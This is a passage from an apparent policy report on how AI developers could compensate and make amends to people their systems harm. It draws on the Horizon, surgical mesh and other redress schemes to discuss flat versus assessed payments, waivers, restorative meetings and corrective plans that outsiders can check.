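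The promise of €30,000 also attracted people who had not been wronged. The agency had to check every application, so families who had lost homes or jobs waited in the same queue as thousands of applicants it eventually rejected. A developer could avoid this by using its own records to identify the worst cases and handling them first.

### Who is eligible, and what proof to ask for

When the Post Office opened the Shortfall Scheme in May 2020, it expected a few hundred modest claims within about three months. It received 2,417 eligible claims by November 2020 and has received more than 12,000 since. *Has financial redress been delivered promptly?*, a chapter of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's 2025 report, found that officials took over two years to decide whether to accept late claims, mainly because they could not agree on who would fund them. The inquiry also blamed the decision to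 create three separate schemes for "very substantial delays". When several companies share responsibility for an AI incident, they should therefore fund a single scheme and agree on how to split the cost later.

A fixed deadline for claims is unfair when people discover the harm at different times. Britain's scheme for people infected by contaminated blood gives those diagnosed after 1 April 2025 up to six years from their diagnosis to claim, according to the National Audit Office's *Government’s compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026). A developer could do the same for people who learn only later that an AI system rejected them or that someone has made a fake image of them.

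The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Recommendations* include redress for close family members who themselves suffered serious harm. This limit is sensible because it covers a child whose family lost its home, but not every relative who was upset.

Developers should not ask claimants for proof that only the developers have. Many postmasters could not document their losses because the Post Office had kept or lost the records, and the government has now promised a separate process for such cases (*Fixed sum appeals and shortfall evidence processes to launch for postmasters*). In the benefits case, the cleaner can supply a payslip and evidence of her debts, but the company that made the tool should find out what the model did. If it has deleted the logs, it should assume her account is right unless there is good evidence against it.

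### Flat sum or individual assessment

Suppose 1,000 people claim against a developer. Of these, 800 lost £10,000 each and 200 lost £100,000 each, so the true loss is £28 million.

| Design | Total payments | The 800 with small losses | The 200 with large losses | Claims to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat £30,000 | £30m | Get £20,000 too much | Get £70,000 too little | 0 |
| Flat £30,000, or assessment on request | £44m | Get £20,000 too much | Get their full loss | 200 |
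| Assessment for everyone | £28m | Get their full loss | Get their full loss | 1,000 |
| Flat £10,000, or assessment on request | £28m | Get their full loss | Get their full loss | 200 |

The flat £30,000 payment gives one group £16 million too much and the other £14 million too little. The total is only £2 million more than the true loss, so the payment looks accurate in the company's accounts. Offering assessment as an option corrects the underpayment but not the overpayment, so it costs £44 million before administration.

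Paying the extra £16 million saves the developer from assessing 800 small claims, so it makes financial sense only if each assessment would cost more than £20,000. By June 2026, legal costs for the Post Office's Shortfall Scheme had reached £90.6 million (*Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026)). The Post Office's *Horizon Shortfall Scheme* reports that 4,988 people had entered the scheme through full assessment. If they accounted for all of its legal costs, the average would be about £18,000 each. That leaves out the cost of staff and claimants' own lawyers, but small claims should cost much less than average, so assessment would probably be cheaper in this example. The better reason for a generous flat sum is that people get their money sooner and don't have to relive the harm to prove it.

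The cheapest design in the table is a flat sum set near the typical small loss. It works so well because everyone in the example lost one of two amounts. Real losses are more spread out, and a person who lost £14,000 might take £10,000 to avoid an argument. A developer could first assess a random sample of 50 claims, then set the flat sum somewhat above the typical small loss.

Horizon losses were similarly uneven. The Post Office offered 3,108 people an average of about £23,000 for shortfalls, and 451 people an average of nearly £100,000 for lost earnings. Ministers chose fixed sums that were "likely to be generous" for many claimants (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business and Trade*). The inquiry thought the £75,000 offer had probably given many people more than they lost, though the evidence was unclear. It also feared that the rising cost of fixed sums would make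 officials less generous with the largest claims. But it was satisfied that without fixed sums the government would still have been many years from finishing the payments.

Claimants also need a way to reverse a wrong choice. They originally had to reject the fixed sum permanently before knowing what an assessment would offer, so the choice was a gamble for many with large losses. The inquiry recommended letting them return to the fixed sum for three months after a first assessed offer, and ministers told MPs that claimants in the convictions scheme now have this right (UK Parliament). People who accepted £75,000 but believe they were owed more will be able to seek permission to appeal.

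### Who decides, and who advises the claimant

The Post Office decides Shortfall claims after an independent panel recommends an amount. It has never offered less than the panel suggested, but it still failed to win claimants' trust. The inquiry found that the Post Office and its advisers were too often adversarial about first offers in large claims. Some offers rose by more than £100,000 after the claimant refused them. MPs heard of an award that rose from £20,000 to £854,000 on appeal. The Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, has argued that it should keep only the fixed-sum cases.

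An independent decision-maker can also be faster. In the Group Litigation scheme, an independent panel took less than 28 working days on average to reach a first decision, and more than 85% of the cases it decided in summer 2025 then settled (*September 2025* (2025)). These claims had already been through negotiation, so both sides had done much of the work. Still, the inquiry thought hundreds of Shortfall claims were stuck mainly because there was no independent person to decide them.

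A private company can hire an administrator to handle claims and wrongly call the process independent. After its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP paid for a claims facility run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg. In 2011 a federal judge ordered BP to stop describing him as "neutral" or completely independent of the company. A developer could instead let the people harmed help choose a panel to decide claims, pay the panel's costs in advance and agree to be bound by its decisions. Claimants should remain free to refuse the panel's awards.

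A high acceptance rate is poor evidence that offers are fair. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Has “Full and Fair Redress” been delivered to Claimants in all schemes?* found that about 84% of people who received early Shortfall offers accepted them. But in a survey, 59% of those who had accepted were dissatisfied with the amount, and only 15% had accepted because they were satisfied. People can also accept an offer because they are exhausted, in debt or afraid of losing it.

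Legal advice would have helped claimants. The Post Office designed the scheme so that people could claim without lawyers, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *The Horizon Shortfall Scheme*. This saved effort on simple claims, but many people did not know which losses they could include. Only 9% of those surveyed took legal advice before preparing a claim. The government refused to pay for advice on choosing between the fixed sum and assessment, while spending up to £30,000 per person on the same advice in the convictions scheme. In October 2025 it accepted all but one of the inquiry's redress recommendations, including funded advice (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 13th October 2025*, 2025). In March 2026, after the scheme had closed to new applicants, MPs were still asking for up-front advice for everyone.

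In the example above, £1,000 of legal advice for each claimant would cost £1 million, about 2% of the £44 million bill. The developer should pay the lawyer's fee whether or not the client accepts the offer, since a lawyer who is paid only if the client settles has a reason to recommend settling.

### Waivers and silence

Companies usually want people who accept compensation to give up the right to sue. A waiver lets the company close the case and predict the total cost, and insurers often insist on one. Signing one is most dangerous when nobody yet knows how bad the harm is. BP's claims facility offered $5,000 to individuals and $25,000 to businesses, with no further proof of loss, if they agreed not to sue. A fisherman who accepted could not claim more if his catch failed to recover.

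The Canadian company Barrick Gold offered support and money to women whom security guards had raped at the Porgera mine in Papua New Guinea, but required them to waive legal claims in return. Most accepted, but eleven refused and later negotiated a better settlement, after which the company paid the others more. The UN human rights office reviewed the case in 2013. It did not rule out waivers, but said they should be as narrow as possible and never cover criminal claims.

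A developer doesn't need a waiver to avoid paying twice. If it has paid someone £30,000 and a court later awards £100,000 for the same harm, it can deduct the earlier payment and owe £70,000. The deduction doesn't prevent further claims, so a waiver may be reasonable for a full, individually assessed payment to someone who has had independent advice. The waiver should cover only harm that both sides know about. A developer should not require one in return for a flat sum that leaves some people far short of full compensation.

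Developers should never make confidentiality a condition of payment, though claimants should be able to ask for it. Someone shown in a fake sexual image, for example, may want privacy, and the developer should agree not to name her or disclose the amount. But a clause that stops her from describing what happened mainly protects the company, because later victims won't learn that there were others. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether people with similar claims received similar amounts.

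### Does the size of a payment matter?

*In money we trust?* (2011), a study by the psychologists Pieter Desmet, David De Cremer and Eric van Dijk, tested whether money repairs trust after one person has treated another unfairly in a financial exchange. The researchers varied the size of the compensation and whether the wrongdoer had clearly acted in bad faith. Paying more than the loss increased trust when there was no clear sign of bad intent, but did little when the intent was plainly bad. Apologies likewise do little to repair trust after integrity failures.

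In a later paper, *What money can't buy* (2014), Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues found that paying people more than they had lost did no better than repaying the exact loss, and could make the payer look less moral. A developer therefore has good reason to cover the whole loss, but shouldn't expect paying extra to increase trust.

In another 2011 experiment, Desmet, De Cremer and van Dijk used a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, the amount grows, and the second player decides how much to return. After the second player kept too much, the first player received either voluntary or forced compensation. Voluntary compensation restored more trust than forced compensation, but only among people with a forgiving disposition.

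These studies involved small sums between strangers and, like the Uber coupon study, measured whether people would deal with the payer again. A mother who needs money for her child's treatment may not care whether a court ordered the payment. The results are a modest reason to offer money before a lawsuit, but they don't show that a compulsory payment is worthless.

### Paying a community

Individual payments work badly when a harm falls on a whole people. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's ranking algorithms had helped spread calls for violence against them. The company had conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent the use of its platform to incite violence. Hardly any refugees could prove that a particular post led to the burning of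 a particular house.

Young refugees in the camps asked Facebook for $1 million for education, about 0.002% of the profit its parent company, Meta, made in 2021. Facebook refused in early 2021, saying it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities".

In its answer, the company treated a claim for remedy as a request for charity. A company can decline to give to charity for any reason, but under the UN Guiding Principles it can't refuse to help remedy a harm it contributed to. The refugees had also chosen the project and knew who would benefit, which made it more credible as a collective remedy. A school can't replace a lost relative or a burned house, so accepting one should not end anyone's individual claim.

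Refugees also sued Meta in California for more than $150 billion, but a federal judge dismissed the case because they had filed too late. Others complained to the Irish office that handles breaches of the OECD's guidelines for companies. In January 2025 a refugee and several human rights groups asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether Meta had misled investors. None of these efforts had produced compensation by then. The complaint to the Commission concerns investors, so the refugees might receive nothing even if it succeeds.

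### What a private developer can't copy

A government can finance a compensation scheme for decades. By February 2026 the UK had paid about £3.5 billion through its schemes and might still have to pay up to £11.4 billion, according to the National Audit Office. But a start-up with a harmful product may have only a few months of cash. When the American asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville went bankrupt, a trust took over its victims' claims. The trust began by paying in full, ran short, and now pays about 5% of a claim's value. A developer could reduce the risk of running short by buying insurance or, as soon as it knows that people have been harmed, putting money into a separate trust that other creditors can't take.

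States also have legal powers that companies lack. Parliament quashed hundreds of postmasters' convictions by statute, and the Dutch government cancelled parents' public debts and paid off many private ones. An AI developer can't order a landlord to cancel an eviction or a bank to correct a credit file. It can pay the arrears and write to the bank, but it needs the landlord and the bank to cooperate.

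Private developers also face different political pressure. Postmasters could lobby the government that owned the Post Office, and redress sped up after public anger grew in January 2024. A private developer's victims may live in twenty countries and have no vote that affects it. But a developer usually has better records than a tax office with paper files, so it could calculate many losses and send payments without waiting for claims. Developers could adopt much of the design of the state schemes, but they lack the same funding, legal powers and political accountability.

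### When the law makes developers pay

How much a developer offers depends partly on what a court could make it pay. In most countries no special law gives people harmed by AI a right to compensation, so they rely on ordinary liability rules. To win a negligence claim, they have to show that the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. In a product liability claim, they have to show that a defective product caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

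The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and anyone injured can claim, whether or not they used the system. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume the product was defective. But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It would not compensate the cleaner for four months of missing benefits, and a woman in a fake image could claim only if she had suffered a medically recognised psychological injury. A separate proposal would have made negligence claims over AI easier, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

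In the United States, the rules on compensation come mainly from state law. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let the state penalise developers, but they do not give victims a new right to sue. Courts have allowed some claims over chatbots to proceed, but Character.AI settled the best-known cases with families before trial. Courts have also not settled how far Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers text or images that an AI system generates.

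Congress is considering two broader proposals, neither of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This rule would suit a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim had no contract with OpenAI over the tests. It would probably do less for people shown in deepfakes, because the user who asked for the image intended it. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would instead apply product liability to AI systems under federal law.

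Even strict liability has a limit, since a developer can't pay out more than it owns. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases when the developer had also risked a disaster too large for it to compensate. Paying for the risk beforehand would give developers a reason to prevent the disaster. But victims in the smaller cases would receive far more than their loss, and courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. Compulsory insurance is a simpler way to make sure there is money for victims, although insurers may refuse to cover the largest risks or charge so much that only the biggest developers can afford it.

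## Restorative meetings between developers and those harmed

A cleaner who lost money because a benefits program misread her payslip could get it all back and still want to ask the chief executive why the company sold the program without a warning. Many British postmasters wanted a similar chance after the Horizon scandal. *Rebuilding Trust* (Simon, 2025) reports what 145 people affected by the scandal told the Restorative Justice Council, the charity Simon runs. They wanted personal apologies and straight answers to their questions, as well as fair compensation.

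A restorative process can provide those answers. Xiao and colleagues counted ten kinds of action taken after AI incidents, and none was a restorative meeting, so the evidence has to come from criminal justice, medicine and the Horizon scandal.

### How the process works

Most processes follow roughly this order. In the example, the cleaner and the company that made the benefits tool are considering a meeting.

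1. **Choosing a facilitator.** The facilitator is a trained person who works for neither side. Unlike a judge, a facilitator doesn't decide who is right, and unlike a mediator in a lawsuit, doesn't try to reach a settlement. The cleaner should be able to reject the company's first suggestion.
2. **Separate preparation.** The facilitator talks to each side alone, often more than once. The cleaner explains what she wants to ask and whom she wants to see. The company has to show that it accepts the basic facts, and it sends her its factual report now so that the meeting doesn't become an argument about dates. Both sides also need to know who may repeat what they hear, and whether a court could use it.
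3. **Consent.** Each side decides whether to go ahead. The cleaner can refuse, pause or leave at any point without affecting her compensation.
4. **The meeting.** The cleaner chooses whether to speak first. She might describe her four months without housing support while the company's staff listen without interrupting or defending themselves. They then answer her questions, and everyone discusses what would put things right.
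5. **A written agreement.** This records who will do what, by when, and how the cleaner will find out. It contains no waiver and no mention of forgiveness.
6. **Follow-up.** The facilitator calls the cleaner a day or two later and again after some weeks, because telling the story can bring back distress. The company reports on each promise by the agreed date, and someone outside the company checks.

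Facilitators usually organise the conversation around a few questions. *Hearing and Responding to the Stories of Survivors of Surgical Mesh* (Wailling, Marshall and Wilkinson, 2019) describes a process for New Zealanders injured by surgical mesh, a netting that surgeons implant to support weakened tissue. The process used four questions: Who has been hurt, and what do they need? Who is responsible, and what are their obligations? How can things be put right? How can we prevent it from happening again? An AI company will be tempted to start with the last question because its engineers know how to answer it, but they can easily fix the wrong thing if they haven't listened to who was hurt and what those people need.

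Some people won't want to meet the company in person. The Restorative Justice Council's *Ministry of Justice evaluation* summarises a study of three British schemes for victims of crime. Participants who had a choice picked indirect mediation, in which a facilitator carries messages between the two sides, more often than a face-to-face meeting. A developer should therefore offer letters as an equal option. A woman shown in a fake sexual image, for example, may want to know why the filter failed without having to meet more strangers who know about the image.

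### Who should attend for the developer

Two or three people from the developer are enough, since a larger group could intimidate someone who comes alone or with a friend. One should have taken part in the decision that led to the harm, or manage the people who did. Another should understand the system well enough to explain it without jargon. Lawyers and press officers should stay away unless the person harmed wants them there.

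At least one of the developer's representatives needs the power to make promises, and the board should put that power in writing before the meeting. In the cleaner's case, the board might allow the chief executive to repay any further loss she can show, arrange another outside test of the program, and promise to answer any larger request within two weeks. A representative without this power can only listen and offer to pass on her concerns, as a call centre has probably already done.

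A large company's local subsidiary may also be unable to commit its parent. The Horizon inquiry anticipated this by applying its recommendation on restorative justice to both Fujitsu Services Limited, the British subsidiary, and Fujitsu Limited, its Japanese parent. But only the subsidiary signed the organisations' joint response for Fujitsu (Department for Business and Trade, 2025). Participants had asked for Fujitsu's chief executive to deal directly with the people affected. Someone harmed by an American chatbot in Canada or Kenya could likewise meet a sincere country manager who has no say over the model.

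New Zealand's Ministry of Health sent its chief medical officer, its chief nursing officer and their principal adviser to listen to patients. *Healing after harm* (Wailling, Wilkinson and Marshall, 2020) reports that one patient had expected officials to be "superior, unfeeling and defensive" and was surprised to find them engaged and supportive. A year later, the officials could still recall individual accounts in detail. One described sitting there "being hated", and attending several meetings in quick succession, on top of their normal jobs, contributed to burnout. A developer should give its representatives time off other work and someone to talk to, and should not send a junior employee to face anger about a senior manager's decision.

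### What trials in criminal cases found

In 2013 Heather Strang, Lawrence Sherman and colleagues reviewed the evidence on restorative meetings for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that publishes systematic reviews. They included only trials that chose at random which cases went to a conference, where offenders met their victims face to face with a trained facilitator and usually relatives or friends of both. They found ten such trials on three continents, covering 1,879 offenders. Some trials used the conference instead of prosecution, and others used it in addition to prosecution.

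Offenders whose cases went to a conference had fewer repeat arrests or convictions over the next two years. The average difference was small, about 0.155 standard deviations, or roughly 44 people in every 100 reoffending instead of 50. Among the 734 victims interviewed, those in the conference group were consistently more satisfied with how the authorities had handled their cases. Strang and colleagues stress that their results apply only where both offender and victim are willing to meet.

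The finding on reoffending is weak evidence about how companies would behave. A burglar who hears what a break-in did to a family may decide never to do it again, and that decision is enough. A chief executive may be as moved by the Kenwood students, but whether a detector's alert brings armed police to another school also depends on the detector's training data and budget, its customers' procedures and dozens of people who never attended the meeting. Most offenders in these trials also faced the police or a court if they didn't cooperate, while a developer can often refuse without facing either. An AI company also usually has far more power than the person it harmed, whereas a teenage thief usually has less power than the authorities who arrange the meeting.

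The finding on satisfaction is more likely to apply to harm caused by AI systems, because it depends on what the victim experiences. But the trials compared conferences with ordinary criminal procedure, in which victims often play little part. Someone harmed by an AI system may have received only an automatic reply, and almost any meeting would be better. A company could therefore report high satisfaction even after a poor meeting.

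### The New Zealand surgical mesh process

Surgeons use mesh to treat hernias, incontinence and sagging pelvic organs. Some patients suffered life-changing injuries from it, and many said that health professionals had not acknowledged them. Some had contemplated suicide. In late 2018 the Ministry of Health began a survey asking how people wanted to tell the authorities about their experiences. Very few of the 423 respondents, who included some health professionals, wanted formal penalties. Most wanted to tell their stories to those responsible and see further harm prevented.

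In June 2019 the ministry formed a design team with the patients' group Mesh Down Under and restorative justice specialists from Victoria University of Wellington. The patients' group therefore helped design the process before it began. The team changed the design after people in the first few meetings blamed other organisations too, especially the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public body that pays for injuries in New Zealand without requiring proof of fault. From August, ACC and several professional colleges sent representatives to listen.

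Between July and October, over 600 people gave their accounts. The team held 32 "listening circles" with 246 people and eight private meetings with 21, and 484 people used an online database. Some people took part in more than one way. In a circle, participants pass an object from hand to hand, and only the person holding it may speak. ACC paid for travel. The organisers told participants beforehand that the process was neither an inquiry nor a complaints procedure, and that it would not resolve their individual cases.

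On 20 November the organisations met to hear what the accounts had shown and agree on what to do. Facilitators used stones to represent the weight of the stories. The meeting produced 19 actions, which the ministry published with the full report in December. The first was to acknowledge publicly how severe the harm had been. Others included an apology from ACC and a review of claims it had declined. Patients had also asked for specialist mesh clinics, checks on surgeons' competence and a register of mesh operations. The Mesh Round Table, a group led by the ministry, became responsible for carrying out the actions.

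The list of organisations that agreed to attend the circles includes no mesh manufacturer, although people in the earlier survey had named manufacturers among those responsible. Some still wanted an apology from Johnson & Johnson afterwards. The process is therefore better evidence of what a regulator, health ministry or compensation body can achieve than of what happens when a manufacturer takes part.

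#### Whether it helped

Wailling and colleagues evaluated the process between May and July 2020 using 215 survey responses and 15 interviews with officials and others who had attended as representatives or helped to plan the actions. Survey respondents rated statements from one (strongly disagree) to five (strongly agree). The median rating was four on most statements about the process, such as whether they had felt heard and safe. It was three on whether the process would improve their own situation or make healthcare safer, and two on whether the public now knew about the harm.

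The evaluators had run the process themselves, and only about half of the people they invited to take the survey completed it. People who had a bad experience may have been less willing to respond to the university. But the evaluators also reported unfavourable results, which makes the good ones more believable. Some participants left the circles feeling angry, drained or traumatised by other people's accounts. Some women could not speak frankly with men present. One person wrote that the emotions the process stirred up "went on for months" and that somebody should have called.

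The main complaint was about the follow-up. By mid-2020, most participants didn't know what progress the organisations had made on the 19 actions. They also said the actions offered too little compensation and psychological support. ACC apologised only after the survey had closed. The pandemic explains some of the delay. The organisations thought they were moving faster than before, and one official said their organisation's partners were now pushing for quicker change than it could manage.

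The ministry did report progress on a public website. But a tracker is useful only if the people concerned know about it, and many didn't know that the Round Table was responsible for the actions. The press statements acknowledging the harm came out around the time of the Whakaari/White Island eruption, which killed 22 people, so few people probably noticed them. An AI developer that publishes a tracker should send every update to each participant, name one person responsible for each action, and show missed deadlines as clearly as completed work. Someone outside the company should decide when an action is complete. Mesh patients similarly wanted an independent advocate in the group that oversaw the actions.

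Protection for future patients took longer still. In August 2023, nearly four years after the circles, New Zealand's director-general of health supported pausing the use of mesh to treat stress urinary incontinence until further safeguards were in place, including checks on surgeons and a register. Patients had asked for both in 2019. Many health professionals thought mesh was safe for most patients when a skilled surgeon used it carefully, so the authorities had a real disagreement to resolve. Meanwhile, people continued to have the operation without safeguards that patients and many doctors had said were necessary.

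The process gave people who had gone unheard for years a respectful hearing, which has value even if nothing else changes. Nobody measured whether their health or finances improved, so the survey doesn't support the word "healing" in the evaluation's title. A developer should not treat the meetings as part of the fix. If the ministry had been dealing with a faulty AI system, it should have restricted the system first and held the circles while the restriction was in force.

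### The Horizon restorative programme

Fujitsu's position resembles that of an AI developer. It built and maintained the Horizon software, and the Post Office treated the output as proof against the people who used it. Paul Patterson, a director of Fujitsu's British subsidiary, told MPs that Horizon had always had bugs and errors and that staff could access it remotely, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He did not know whether anyone had told the postmasters this for their defence. An AI company whose customer accuses people based on a model's output would face similar questions about what it knew and whom it told.

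Post Office executives had started meeting postmasters by 2021, although the Post Office at first rejected a restorative justice programme, Nick Wallis reported in Post Office Scandal's *Restorative Justice Council Subpostmaster report pt 1 arrives*. By September 2024, 64 such meetings had taken place, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Restorative Justice*. They led to small but useful steps, such as references for postmasters and local newspaper articles explaining that a postmaster was innocent. Lawyers for the postmasters wanted much more, including counselling, bursaries for children whose education had suffered, and a memorial. Patterson declined to commit Fujitsu to producing proposals for the inquiry, and the inquiry's chair thought the company had agreed somewhat reluctantly to resume talks.

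In July 2025 the inquiry recommended that the government's business department, Fujitsu and the Post Office publish a report by 31 October on any restorative programme they had agreed, or on their progress towards one. The three organisations commissioned the Restorative Justice Council, which held five listening sessions in person and two online. They stayed away at the council's request so that participants could criticise them freely. The council also noticed that some people were missing, and that South Asian postmasters, some of whom described overt racism, could face barriers because of language and their standing within close communities. It planned translation services and separate sessions for postmasters' children.

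#### From pilot to programme

The pilot ran from October 2025 to March 2026. It included a telephone listening service that Fujitsu paid for, and plans for group circles, individual meetings, indirect communication and a support network in Northern Ireland. The council trained staff from the three organisations. Patterson told MPs in January that about 150 postmasters had engaged with the process and asked for further meetings. He said the council had advised that unstructured meetings could do harm. He had already had a very difficult meeting with Lost Chances, a group for postmasters' adult children, and the mental health support he hoped to arrange was not arranged. The advice seems sound, although a company could also use it to justify putting off meetings.

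By the time the full programme launched, the council had engaged more than 250 people, according to the Post Office's *Restorative Justice Council launches national, independent programme for Horizon Scandal* (2026). The programme began in April 2026, with joint funding from the department, Fujitsu and the Post Office for an initial five years. It is open to postmasters and their families, including people harmed by Capture, an older Post Office accounting program. They can choose:

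- a meeting with representatives of any of the three organisations, alone or in a group;
- letters or other messages that the council passes on;
- a listening session or wellbeing support, with no contact with the organisations at all.

The Department for Business and Trade's *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2026) says the meetings should let people receive personal apologies and learn how the organisations have changed. The commitment is for "up to 5 years initially", which is a little weaker than a commitment to five years. Fujitsu's share of the programme's cost is separate from its contribution to compensation.

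The results published so far mostly describe preparation. In July 2026 the Restorative Justice Council's *Putting Postmasters at the Centre of the Horizon Response* described listening support, work with the organisations' representatives and routes into dialogue, but did not report the number of meetings, agreements or promises kept. Shortly before the programme started, the Post Office's *Restorative justice* put the number of its own meetings at "over 70". The number was 64 in September 2024, which suggests only a handful of meetings in about eighteen months, though some postmasters may have been waiting for the new programme.

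It is too early to expect proof of lasting benefit, but the council could publish how many people asked for a meeting, how long they waited, and how many promises the organisations made and kept. The council has good reason to protect participants' privacy, but it could publish these figures without identifying anyone. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a public dashboard on the inquiry's recommendations, but this is no substitute for those figures. The recommendation on restorative justice required only a report, so the organisations could satisfy it without meeting any postmasters.

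### Objections and safeguards

One participant in the Horizon sessions described the contest as "David versus many Goliaths". A company has lawyers, records and trained speakers, and the other side may be one exhausted person. Independent facilitators, a paid adviser and a chance to talk to other victims beforehand all help to reduce this imbalance during the meeting, but afterwards the company decides whether to keep its word. Horizon participants wanted the Post Office to face financial penalties if it missed agreed outcomes, but the options announced in March 2026 don't include them. An AI developer could sign the agreement as a contract, with a fixed payment to the person harmed for each missed deadline. Its lawyers would then probably let it promise less, but a few enforceable promises are more useful to the person harmed than a long list she can't enforce.

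*Funding by the wrongdoer* is harder to avoid, since the alternative is to make victims or taxpayers pay, but short-term funding can threaten the facilitators' independence. The Restorative Justice Council had funding only until the end of March 2026 and then needed its three sponsors to agree to more, so it had to negotiate with the organisations it was supposed to be independent of. Post Office's *Restorative Justice Support Services* (2025) puts the initial contract at £552,950 before tax, which would be a significant sum for many charities. A developer can reduce the pressure on facilitators by putting several years' funding into a trust at the start and letting the people harmed help choose the trustees. Only the trustees should be able to hire or dismiss the facilitators. Joint funding, as in the Horizon programme, keeps any single company from having control, but all three funders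 there have a reason to prefer a quiet process.

No safeguard fully solves the problem of former executives who refuse to meet the people harmed. The BBC's *Post Office justice measures could include special stamp for victims* reports that postmasters can ask to meet Paula Vennells, who ran the Post Office during part of the scandal, but that she and other former executives can refuse. The problem could be acute in AI, where senior staff change jobs often. A company's employment and severance contracts can require people to help with investigations, which would at least establish the facts. But requiring them to take part in a restorative meeting wouldn't be useful, because an apology means little from someone contractually obliged to be there. The current chief executive can accept responsibility for the company but can't explain what a predecessor was thinking. People who need that explanation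 may have to rely on a court or a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses.

A meeting is also good publicity for the developer. On the day the council published its July update, Fujitsu's *Update from the Restorative Justice Council on the Horizon Programme* (2026) said that the company was "fully committed" to supporting the work and did not mention its unpaid contribution to compensation. A short statement of support is harmless and may encourage people to come forward. But a developer should agree never to publish photographs, quotations or accounts of a meeting without the participants' permission. It can publish the tracker instead. Participants should stay free to speak to anyone about their own experience, and facilitators should be able to withdraw and say why if the developer breaks this agreement.

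The last worry is *pressure to forgive*. People can feel that they are expected to forgive even if nobody asks them to, especially when a chief executive has flown in and is close to tears. Preparation is the best protection. The facilitator can tell the cleaner privately that she may stay angry, and tell the chief executive not to ask for forgiveness, which was the least important part of an apology in Lewicki and colleagues' experiments. Simon is quoted in the Restorative Justice Council's *RJC publishes second Horizon report shaped by those harmed* (2026) as saying that the process "is not about forcing closure or reconciliation". Letting people stop after a listening session, as the Horizon programme does, makes that easier to believe. The follow-up call also helps, because some people will realise only at home that they agreed to something out of politeness.

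### When not to hold a meeting

A developer shouldn't propose a restorative meeting while it denies the basic facts. The person harmed would have to argue with the people who caused the harm about whether it happened, as many postmasters had to do for years. The two sides can still meet if they disagree about details, or if the developer honestly doesn't know yet what happened. But if Omnilert still believes that its process worked as intended at Kenwood, the students would gain little from hearing that in person.

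A developer should also stop the harm before it proposes a meeting. xAI could not reasonably have invited women to discuss fake images of them in early January 2026, while Grok was still producing more. A police investigation is another reason for caution. When Patterson spoke to MPs, detectives were investigating 54 people over Horizon. The employees who know most may refuse to talk because of legal advice, and a victim who is also a witness could damage a prosecution by discussing the evidence.

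Unpaid claims complicate these meetings. A developer that offers to meet someone it still owes money is asking for trust it hasn't earned, and the person may fear that speaking frankly will affect their compensation. This problem arose in the Horizon programme, where participants complained about the pace of compensation in 2025. In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", as the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) reported.

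A strict rule that payment must come before any meeting would hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. Many postmasters are elderly, and some have died while waiting. If the Post Office had to pay every claim before meeting anyone, an eighty-year-old widow might never get to ask her questions. The developer should instead pay whatever it accepts that it owes before suggesting a meeting, but agree to one at any time if the person harmed asks. Staff who decide claims should not attend.

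Listening sessions without the company carry fewer of these risks, so people can attend them while the facts, the payments or a prosecution are still unsettled. An AI developer could fund sessions modelled on the Horizon ones within weeks of an incident. Meetings with the company could follow for those who still wanted them. In the cleaner's case, the chief executive would offer to meet her once her arrears and debts were paid, giving her a facilitator's phone number and no deadline for a reply.

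## Correcting the system and showing that the correction works

After a developer has listened to the people it harmed, it still has to convince them that the system won't harm others in the same way. New Zealand patients harmed by surgical mesh got a list of promised actions, but most couldn't find out what had happened with those actions. AI companies change the system itself after only about one reported incident in ten, and even then outsiders can seldom tell whether the change worked.

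### A plan that outsiders can check

A useful corrective plan names the cause it addresses, the change, an owner, a date and a measure of success. It provides for an independent check and a report back to the people harmed. Suppose investigators find that officials at Kenwood High School cancelled the false gun alert, but the police officers on their way never heard about it. Using invented details, the table compares a typical plan with one that the four students could check.

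| Part of the plan | Typical version | Version the students could check |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "A communication issue" | The cancellation went to school staff but not to the police dispatcher |
| Change | "Improved procedures" | One button cancels the alert for everyone who received it |
| Owner | "Our safety team" | The county's head of school security, by name |
| Date | "In the coming months" | In use at every school by 1 March |
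| Measure | "Better coordination" | In unannounced drills, the dispatcher gets the cancellation within 30 seconds |
| Independent check | "A thorough internal review" | A tester whom the families helped to choose runs 300 drills |
| Report back | A press release | The tester sends the result to the four students, then to every family |

The cause is the most important part of the plan, because the other six parts depend on it. Omnilert could finish a more accurate detector on time and pass an outside test, but that would not help a cancellation reach the police. A serious incident will often need separate plans for its technical and organisational causes.

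The plan should also set out what happens if the test fails. Here, the county could stop sending alerts to the police until the cancellation system passes. Without such a rule, a bad result only leads to another promise. The tester needs the right to publish the result whether the system passes or fails, and a fee that doesn't depend on the outcome.

### Changes ranked by how hard they are to undo

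Some corrections last much longer than others. The table starts with those that a company can reverse most easily.

| Change | How the company could undo it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Statement or promise | Do nothing | Only the words |
| Filter, or new hidden instructions to the model | An engineer edits a file, without telling anyone | How the system behaves on the day they test it |
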